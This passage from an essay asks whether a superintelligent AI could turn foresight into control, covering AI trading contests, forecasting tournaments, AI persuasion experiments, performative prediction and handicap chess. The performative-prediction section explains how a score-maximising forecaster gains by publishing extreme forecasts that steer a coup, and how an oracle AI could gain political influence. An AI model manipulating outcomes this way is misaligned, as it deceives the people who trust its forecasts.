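By late September, the fund had lost about nine tenths of its money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue in which 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion and took over most of the fund. They closed it by early 2000 with a modest profit. Unlike the original partners, the new owners had enough money to wait for at least some of the prices to recover.

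The partners did not have perfect foresight, though. They were right about many of the price gaps but badly underestimated the risk that the gaps would widen together. The fund's positions were also too large to sell quickly without moving prices, and rivals who knew about them could trade against the fund.

A defender of the risk argument can say that a superintelligence would have foreseen the danger and borrowed less. This is plausible, because it would only need to know that a panic could happen, not when. But a trader who borrows less earns less, and one who starts with little money can grow quickly only by borrowing or by attracting investors. An AI in that position would have to persuade lenders or investors to trust it through its losses, even if it knew the losses were temporary.

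### AI systems as traders

Since 2025, researchers and companies have let AI systems trade by themselves. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research firm Nof1 in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that Alibaba's Qwen gained 22.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 62 per cent. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek, finished second with $10,489.

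Such results depend heavily on luck. According to Asianet Newsable, Nof1 itself warned that its early results might be due to luck. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a six-week test in which DeepSeek finished last, losing 15.1 per cent, although Qwen came first again, gaining nearly 10 per cent. ForkLog (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 won Alpha Arena's next season with an average gain of 12 per cent. A version of the same model then lost 20 per cent in another real-money test early in 2026.

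*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Several AI systems made money in live trading, and many did better than buying and holding the asset. One system based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gained about 41 per cent trading Tesla shares, but a good return on one company's shares over a short period is weak evidence of skill.

Wang tried to separate skill from luck by running six small and medium-sized models 91 times on three periods of American stock market history. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No model earned a statistically significant return in any run beyond what its exposure to the market and to certain types of share would explain. A random share from the same industry would have done about as well as the one the model chose.

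The models followed instructions reliably but could not tell which shares would rise. When Wang told a version of GPT-5.6 to keep 30 per cent of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, it cut its shareholdings by about 30 percentage points in every comparison. The models' weak point was prediction, which sceptics take to be AI's surest advantage.

One of Wang's checks resembles the crystal ball experiment, because a model trading in a past year may remember what happened next. When Wang asked the same version of GPT-5.6 how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, it named the right direction 75 per cent of the time without any data, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The 91 runs included 2022, but none earned a significant return from choosing shares. The models may have failed to use what they remembered when trading, although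 a single year is too short to rule out a modest benefit.

### Good forecasts that lose money

Prediction markets allow a more direct comparison between forecasts and profits. Users buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 per cent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 23 models on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

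GPT-5 forecast about as well as the market, scoring 0.184 to the market prices' 0.187. But when Yang and colleagues bet $1 on every contract according to GPT-5's forecasts, they got back an average of 94.3 cents per dollar. Betting according to the market's own probabilities returned 89.9 cents.

An accurate forecast can lose money because a profit requires the market to be wrong by more than the cost of trading. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 70 per cent chance of happening, while the market price implies 72 per cent. A contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen costs 28 cents and is worth 30 cents on average, so a fee of 2 cents removes the profit. The test also included a bet on every contract, even those where the model's forecast was close to the market price. A trader who skipped these might have lost less.

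Grady and colleagues tested forecasting and betting together. They gave five models detailed football statistics and had each bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. Every model lost money on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 7.9 per cent, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6 per cent. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

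The main cause was that the models' forecasts were worse than the bookmakers', whose odds also included a margin of about 5.3 per cent. But many models also failed to follow their own plans. In seven runs, a model wrote a program to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version but repeatedly misformatted its commands, and it ended one run by accidentally staking 98 per cent of its remaining money on a single match.

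Models seemed to do better when they kept updating their methods. Runs in which they did so lost 11.1 per cent on average, compared with 70.0 per cent for runs in which they never did. The stronger models also adapted most, so their better results may have other causes too. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet only pennies for the rest of the season, which protected its money but could not earn a profit.

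In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a real prediction market. After 57 days, the models had lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent. A model's results depended most on how accurate its first forecast on a market was, and next on whether it increased its bets when it was right. The bets were too small to move prices, so price impact did not cause the losses. On Polymarket, another prediction market, the same models lost only 1.1 per cent on average over four weeks, but they made far fewer trades there, and one made none.

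LLM agents that trade users' own money have trouble deciding when to sell. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) found that 43.2 per cent of positions were at least 3 per cent ahead at some point in their first 24 hours, but nearly half of these still ended in a loss. A fixed rule that closed positions at preset gains and losses would have improved results by 0.39 per cent per position. Some of the early gains were probably due to chance rather than correct forecasts, but the rule would have captured more of them than the agents did.

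### The knowing-doing gap

Poor trading results can come from bad forecasts, bad decisions or bad luck. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task to check whether a model acts on what it has just worked out. A player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with different average rewards and has to find the best one. Always pressing the button that has paid best so far is risky, because a better one may not have been tried enough to show a higher average.

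A standard method scores each button by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward, and the player presses the button with the highest score. In one common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button. Suppose button A has averaged a reward of 0.5 over 20 presses and button B gave 0.3 on its only press. A scores about 1.05 and B about 2.77, so the player should press B next, even though A has the higher average reward.

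Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written calculations. But when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

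Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for good results. The models explored more and made better choices. They conclude that this training narrows the gap, but their main results do not include a repeat of the 27-billion-parameter test after training. When the largest model was made to try every button first, it performed nearly as well as the standard method. Much of its shortfall therefore came from exploring too little, not from a general inability to act on information.

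*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test on models with 7 billion parameters. A model trained to read research papers made the right choice 50.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was right, compared with 41.6 per cent for a standard model of the same size. But the trained model reasoned correctly in only 16.5 per cent of steps, so most of its mistakes began with faulty reasoning.

Models that reason at length before answering show a much larger improvement in at least one setting. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that they could complete only by using an external tool, such as a search engine. It measured how often a model recognised that it needed the tool but didn't use it, then subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for a standard version of Qwen3 and 2.0 for a version trained to reason first. A model with a small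 difference may still sometimes fail to use a tool it has recognised it needs, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out in this measure.

The gap between foreseeing and acting persists. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a model that, while moving through a simple grid, correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to go in that direction anyway. The paper gives only three such cases, as illustrations.

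The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model that can write a correct procedure but not carry it out can pass the procedure to an ordinary computer program, which will follow it exactly. But the model still has to run the program, as the unused Kelly calculations in the football test show. In that test, the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used systematic rules for their stakes and never lost everything. The improvement was in how they managed their money, since their forecasts were still slightly worse than the bookmakers'.

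## Elections, wars and persuasion: forecasting people and moving them

A trader can profit from a good forecast without changing anyone's mind, but somebody who wants to win an election or prevent a war has to change what other people do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are most confident in these predictions for humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools.

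Their reason is that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove, and that trained people are already close to this limit. Suppose an event has a probability q of happening, given everything anyone could find out, and a forecaster gives it a probability p. The forecaster's average Brier score is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so better forecasting can shrink only the second. If q is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average and one who says 60 per cent scores 0.22.

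In *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, Douthat imagines a far larger improvement, a machine that could name the month and the conspirators of a coup, and also predict the result of a battle in a particular province and the events that would follow. He doubts that any intelligence could do this. He contrasts the machine with superforecasters, the top performers in the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied. Early in the Syrian civil war, an average commentator might have given President Assad a 40 per cent chance of losing power within six months, while superforecasters put it below 25 per cent. The difference is useful, but a statesman couldn't rely on it for a string of victories.

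The amount of irreducible error in a forecast depends on what information the forecaster can get. A coup that looks like chance to a newspaper reader may look almost certain to someone who has read the plotters' messages. If a machine named the conspirators, its success might come more from surveillance than from reasoning.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates its "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. According to Epoch AI, scores are adjusted for difficulty and run from 0 to 100 per cent, and an uninformed guess scores 50 per cent.

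In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it would still score at least this far behind them by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Earlier in the year, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

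Failing to find a difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they are equally good, and this comparison is indirect. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered other questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line*, an analysis of how the benchmark calculates its scores, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, and these carry as much weight as their 521 dataset questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters object that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but both objections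 are reasonable.

People and AI systems also answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Entrants can keep updating their forecasts, and they earn more points the closer a forecast is to the truth and the longer it stays there. Questions in the summer of 2026 included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth, and that no AI had won before.

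Shortly before the end of the contest, the eventual winner, a bot called laertes, had a fairly small lead over the best human, with 661 points to 621 on 20 August (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The runner-up was a system from the London company Mantic. One of its early forecasts gave Abelardo De La Espriella a roughly 40 per cent chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30 per cent (CNA, *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting*, 2026). He won, but a single result can't show which forecast was better.

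The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, so Metaculus runs a stricter test. A team of its professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the best bots, and the bots don't see either side's forecasts in advance. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
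| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the spring, the professional and bot teams shared 99 questions. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 per cent of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap between the teams was far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

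These results may mean that people and machines are both near the limit of what anyone can foresee, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or that machines are passing the human level and will keep improving. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots' score should now stay close to zero. Forecasting skill varies widely among people, which is one reason to doubt that human performance marks the limit. Hindustan Times cites 2015 research in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Before anyone had studied superforecasters, the ordinary forecasters' performance might have looked like the limit.

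Much of the recent progress in AI forecasting comes from speed. de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. A human team with enough time and translators could do the same, but few teams would bother for one forecast. Nobody knows yet how well AI forecasters would do on questions several years ahead, because capable ones have not existed long enough to check.

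### Individual lives and chaotic brains

The best evidence that people are hard to predict comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction.

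The organisers revealed the outcomes for half of the families for the teams to train their models on. They judged the 160 valid entries on families whose outcomes they had kept back. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

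The challenge leaves open whether anyone could do better. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families. They traced some of the error to events and relationships that the survey had missed or that happened after the last interview, and the rest to the limits of learning complicated patterns from a few thousand families. A superintelligence could learn more from the same records, and could gather better ones, but it would still not know about later events such as a car accident.

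A crowd can be predictable even when its members are not. If a million voters each decided by tossing a coin, one candidate's share would usually fall within a tenth of a percentage point of 50 per cent. Real voters respond to the same news, and a forecaster's errors about that news do not cancel out. Still, pollsters don't need to know how any particular person will vote. A coup, by contrast, may depend on whether one colonel changes sides, so the plots in Douthat's example are among the hardest political events to foresee.

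AI Impacts argues that some behaviour is unpredictable in principle. When activity in a network of neurons is chaotic, small errors grow substantially in less than a second, as they do on the pinball board, so even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. AI Impacts adds that not all brain activity is chaotic, that chaotic activity can have stable averages, and that people often predict one another well by imagining themselves in the other's place. These are large exceptions. For example, someone who has voted for the same party for 40 years will probably do so again, even if some of their brain activity is chaotic.

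AI Impacts also applies the argument to manipulation. Some people imagine that a superintelligence could simulate a person, try thousands of opening remarks on the simulation and use the one that works best. This plan fails if nobody can simulate a brain accurately enough. AI Impacts infers that the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, but it had not checked this against evidence. Persuasion also doesn't usually require such an elaborate plan. A speaker can adjust each sentence to the listener's response, much as a pinball player corrects the ball without foreseeing its whole path.

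### What happened when AI tried to persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. The partner, chosen at random, was a human persuader, a persuasive AI, or an AI that chatted about something neutral. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had.

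The table shows how many points further each group of persuaders moved opinion than the neutral chat did, and how much further AI moved it than that group did.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
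| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win a £1,000 prize. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual was estimated to be as persuasive as the average AI. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

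AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. This restriction reduced its checkable factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving false information.

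This result undermines part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They accept that machines are much faster than people but think speed is irrelevant to most real tasks. In text conversations, speed seems to account for most of AI's advantage. The result also shows that AI can persuade people without simulating anyone's brain, because the models followed a general instruction to provide information.

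A fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Those who answered did so a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

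The experiments also did not test persuasion against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier evaluation in which participants could give £20 to charity, because people often donate willingly. A £1 donation is an even weaker test, and poor evidence of whether AI could persuade a guard to open a locked door or the residents in Fukuyama's city to accept higher water charges. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. A finance minister may not spend 14 minutes reading a chatbot's messages, and may trust a colleague's advice more.

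But an agent can gain political influence without getting anyone to harm themselves, since voters usually lose nothing by choosing one candidate over another. Suppose a campaign persuaded a tenth of the electorate to have such a conversation, and each point of opinion change became a point of vote share among them. The lasting effect of 1.9 points would then move the overall result by about 0.2 points, enough to decide only a very close election. If the conversations took place on the eve of the vote and kept their full effect, the result would move by about 1.3 points. Both figures are generous, because people change their minds more easily about a policy they have rarely considered than about a party they have supported for years. An opposing campaign could also use AI to talk to the same voters.

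### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster can affect events without trying to persuade anyone. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the example of a sound bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank runs out of cash and the rumour comes true. Merton also recognised the opposite case, in which people respond to a prophecy in a way that prevents it, as when farmers who expect a glut of wheat plant something else.

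Juan Perdomo and three co-authors gave the problem a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if publishing or using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. When a forecaster updates a model on new data, the updated model changes the outcomes again. Perdomo and his co-authors call a prediction performatively stable if it is still the best available after people have responded to it.

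A coup is a good example, because officers often want to join whichever side they expect to win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that plotters seize broadcasting stations for this reason, to convince the rest of the army that they have already succeeded. Suppose that everybody trusts one forecaster, and that when it publishes a probability p of success, the coup's actual chance becomes

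q = 0.1 + 0.8p

Publishing a forecast of 30 per cent makes the actual chance 34 per cent. Correcting the forecast to 34 per cent raises the chance to about 37 per cent, and further corrections lead towards a stable forecast of 50 per cent, where the published and actual chances agree. The corrections settle down because each point added to the forecast moves the actual chance by less than a point. If it moved the chance by more than a point, every correction would carry the forecast further from 50 per cent, until it ended near certainty one way or the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated updating settles down if people respond weakly enough to the predictions.

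The following table shows what the forecaster can expect from each choice. As before, a lower Brier score is better.

| Published chance | Actual chance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A scoring rule that rewards honest weather forecasts can reward manipulation in this case, because the only forecast of the four that is exactly right gets the worst score. A forecaster that cared only about its score would announce that the coup was certain to succeed or certain to fail, since either announcement makes the outcome easier to predict. It would also be right nine times in ten, which would give people a reason to keep trusting it.

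The forecaster in this example can raise the coup's chance from 10 to 90 per cent because people trust it and will act on what it publishes. It needs no soldiers, money or talent for argument. An oracle AI could have the same influence if enough people consulted it, even if nobody had given it a political goal.

This influence works only where the outcome depends on what people expect. Predicting victory for an army that has run out of ammunition won't make it win. Other forecasters can also publish different numbers, and people who suspect manipulation can ignore all of them. Real responses are usually much weaker than in the example. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood and colleagues found that Americans who saw a candidate's probability of winning became more certain about the result than those who saw the expected vote share. In a game with small payments, players were less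 likely to vote when the odds were lopsided. A real forecast could reduce turnout in the same way, but its effect on who wins would depend on which side's supporters stayed at home.

### From a forecast to a political outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction still narrowly holds. Trained humans and AI now forecast about equally well, and AI has not clearly beaten the best human teams in any test. But the prediction is about future AI, and the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in little more than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that AI would match the very best human forecasters in about six months. Clear, repeated wins by bots over the professional team would refute the prediction, at least for events a few months ahead.

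Nobody has properly tested their second prediction, because the persuasion experiments asked people to give up little or nothing. The claim behind it, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, looks wrong for text conversations. AI's lead over champion debaters was about half the size of the debaters' own effect. That lead might carry over to high-stakes requests, but people resist harder when they have more to lose, so it could disappear.

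So far, the clearest gains from AI's political forecasts have been financial. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch has earned 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, though the top few results among so many traders always involve some luck. According to CNA, companies and government agencies already use forecasts from Mantic, which does not name its customers. There is no well-documented case of an AI's better forecasts helping anyone decide an election or a war.

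Governments have had accurate political forecasts without being able to control the outcome. From late 2021, American intelligence agencies warned that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States published much of what they knew, partly to deter it. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. Russia invaded six days later. The warnings helped Western governments prepare sanctions and military aid. But preventing the war would have required changing Putin's decision, and the American government had no way to do so that it was willing to use.

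The forecasting tournaments would not reveal an ability to do better, because they test predictions of what will happen, while a politician needs to know what would happen under each plan. De Neufville thinks using forecasts may now be harder than making them, because decision-makers have to understand why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. He expects AI to help, since it can answer far more follow-up questions than a panel of human experts.

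Campaigns can check such answers by trying a message on randomly chosen voters and comparing them with the rest. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman collected 49 field experiments of this kind in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of calls, visits, letters and advertisements on voters' choice of candidate was zero. They did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day, but these faded. They also found effects when campaigns faced an unusually unpopular opponent and invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. An AI could run many more of these trials and learn from them faster, but it would still need a candidate, access to the voters and a contest close enough for a few votes to decide.

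## Handicap chess and Go: how far skill makes up for a worse position

In handicap chess, the stronger player starts without a piece, and in handicap Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. The handicap at which both players win equally often shows how large a disadvantage the stronger player's skill can make up for. We can't run the same test on an election or a war, because nobody can replay it with one side's resources cut by a known amount.

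### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a match against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. They could not predict its moves, because that would take at least Stockfish's skill at chess, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that the more capable an AI is at steering events in the real world, the harder it will be to predict its individual actions and the easier it will be to predict that it will reach its goal.

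Although the moves determine the result, an observer can be unsure which of a vast number of possible games will follow and still know that Stockfish wins nearly all of them.

Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings. If an opponent's rating is d points higher, a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes how its author, an amateur rated about 1,100, played against a version of Stockfish rated about 3,549. The Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game without a handicap.

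The earlier cases were about whether foresight gives control, but in the Stockfish example the foresight comes from control. We can predict the winner only because the program keeps choosing moves that lead to a win. As with the thermostat, the result can be predictable even when the path isn't, if something keeps correcting the path.

But confidence in Stockfish comes from its record of winning from equal positions. If it started with only a king against a full set of pieces, the same observer would expect it to lose. To apply the comparison to a superintelligence, one has to know something about its starting position as well as its skill.

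### The extra-stones argument

A commenter on Heninger's pinball essay made this objection using Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The commenter argued that even an infinitely intelligent player, if limited to Go moves, would lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones, and that each further gain in intelligence would be worth fewer stones than the last.

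The argument is correct about a large enough handicap, but it does not establish how many stones are enough. Whether the limit matters in practice depends on that number.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* looks for the equivalent handicap in chess, using games between an amateur and Stockfish. The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it played without its two bishops. When Stockfish played without a rook, the amateur took about 50 games to get a first win, and when it played without a knight, the amateur lost every game.

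The amateur's main method was to exchange pieces. By the usual count, a knight or bishop is worth 3 points, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. After both sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the totals are 27 and 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and the opponent has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was worth much less than 5 points in practice, because a rook usually stays in a corner until late in the game, and Stockfish could win back the difference before the amateur brought it into play.

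In the experiment, a weak player with an extra queen easily beat Stockfish, a superhuman program. This seems to support the sceptic, but Stockfish's developers did not design it to play without a queen.

### Programs trained to play from behind

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that uses a neural network. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the program's ordinary networks got worse quickly as more pieces were removed from their side. Missing bishops caused particular trouble because the networks seemed to play as though the bishops were still there. The developers then trained networks specifically for handicap games.

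The table shows how versions of Leela have since scored against strong players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A time limit of 3+2, a form of fast chess called blitz, gives the human three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Opponent | Leela | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15+10 | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 | 3 |
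| Knight | 3+2 | Awonder Liang | 8 | 2 |
| Knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 14 | 2 |
| Rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Rook | mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5 | 14.5 |
| Rook | 90+30 | Players at a Jerusalem club | 22 | 9 |
| Queen for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 14 | 20 |

All four named players are grandmasters, the highest rank in chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives Lenderman's results, and its *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives Liang's. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the handicap bots, gives Nakamura's in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Before the rook match, Kaufman said in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that he expected that handicap to be "pretty competitive" for Nakamura.

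Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the most recent contest, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters, the next rank down, failed before Xiong won the prize. The best of the others lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to an even score.

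Leela can even compete with grandmasters when it starts without its queen and gets nothing in return. Nakamura drew a match at this handicap in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that another grandmaster, Nikita Petrov, playing black, won 21 games, drew 15 and lost 79. He scored about 25 per cent, whereas an amateur had beaten Stockfish nine times in ten at the same handicap. Stockfish is also superhuman from an equal start, so the difference must come largely from how the two programs play when they are behind.

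Leela still loses if the handicap is large enough. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a near-beginner who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess describes losing several times at queen odds, but winning on the ninth attempt when Leela played without its bishops and knights. The article collects thousands of online games, but says they probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested.

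### How Leela wins from lost positions

A player who starts without a queen would lose to a perfect opponent whatever they did, but against a person some moves are much better than others. In an invented example, a solid move saves the game 5 times in 100, while a riskier move gives up another pawn but sets a problem that the opponent fails to solve 30 times in 100. A program built to assume perfect replies would have no basis for choosing the riskier move, but one that can predict human mistakes would.

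Leela's developers trained the chess engine with a model of how people typically play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the weaker side often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. In an example from the chess site Lichess, Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position. The retreat makes sense against an amateur who tries to exchange everything. Lichess also explains that a player who sets out to exploit someone's habits becomes exploitable in turn.

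In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often steered toward blocked positions in which its opponent could hardly make progress without giving material back. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. Long games help the side that is behind, as a simple model shows. If a person has a fixed chance of making a serious mistake on each move, and one such mistake loses the whole advantage, then the chance of losing the advantage grows with the length of the game.

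| Chance of a serious mistake per move | No mistakes in 40 moves | No mistakes in 70 moves | At most one mistake in 70 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 24% | 59% |
| 1% | 67% | 49% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column represents a larger handicap, which lets the person survive one mistake. Over 70 moves, a person who errs on 2 per cent of moves but can survive one mistake keeps the advantage 59 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for someone who errs half as often but can't survive any. Resources and skill can therefore each make up for a lack of the other. But Leela cannot take the advantage from the player in the bottom row, who never makes a serious mistake.

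Real mistakes are not spread evenly like this, since they are more likely in complicated positions and when time is short. Still, the Jerusalem games broadly fit the pattern. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) measured the human players' accuracy, meaning how closely their moves matched Stockfish's judgement. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, even with an extra rook, and some people lost with an accuracy of 90 to 92 per cent. One serious error usually made the game close, and smaller errors then decided it.

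### More time and stronger opponents

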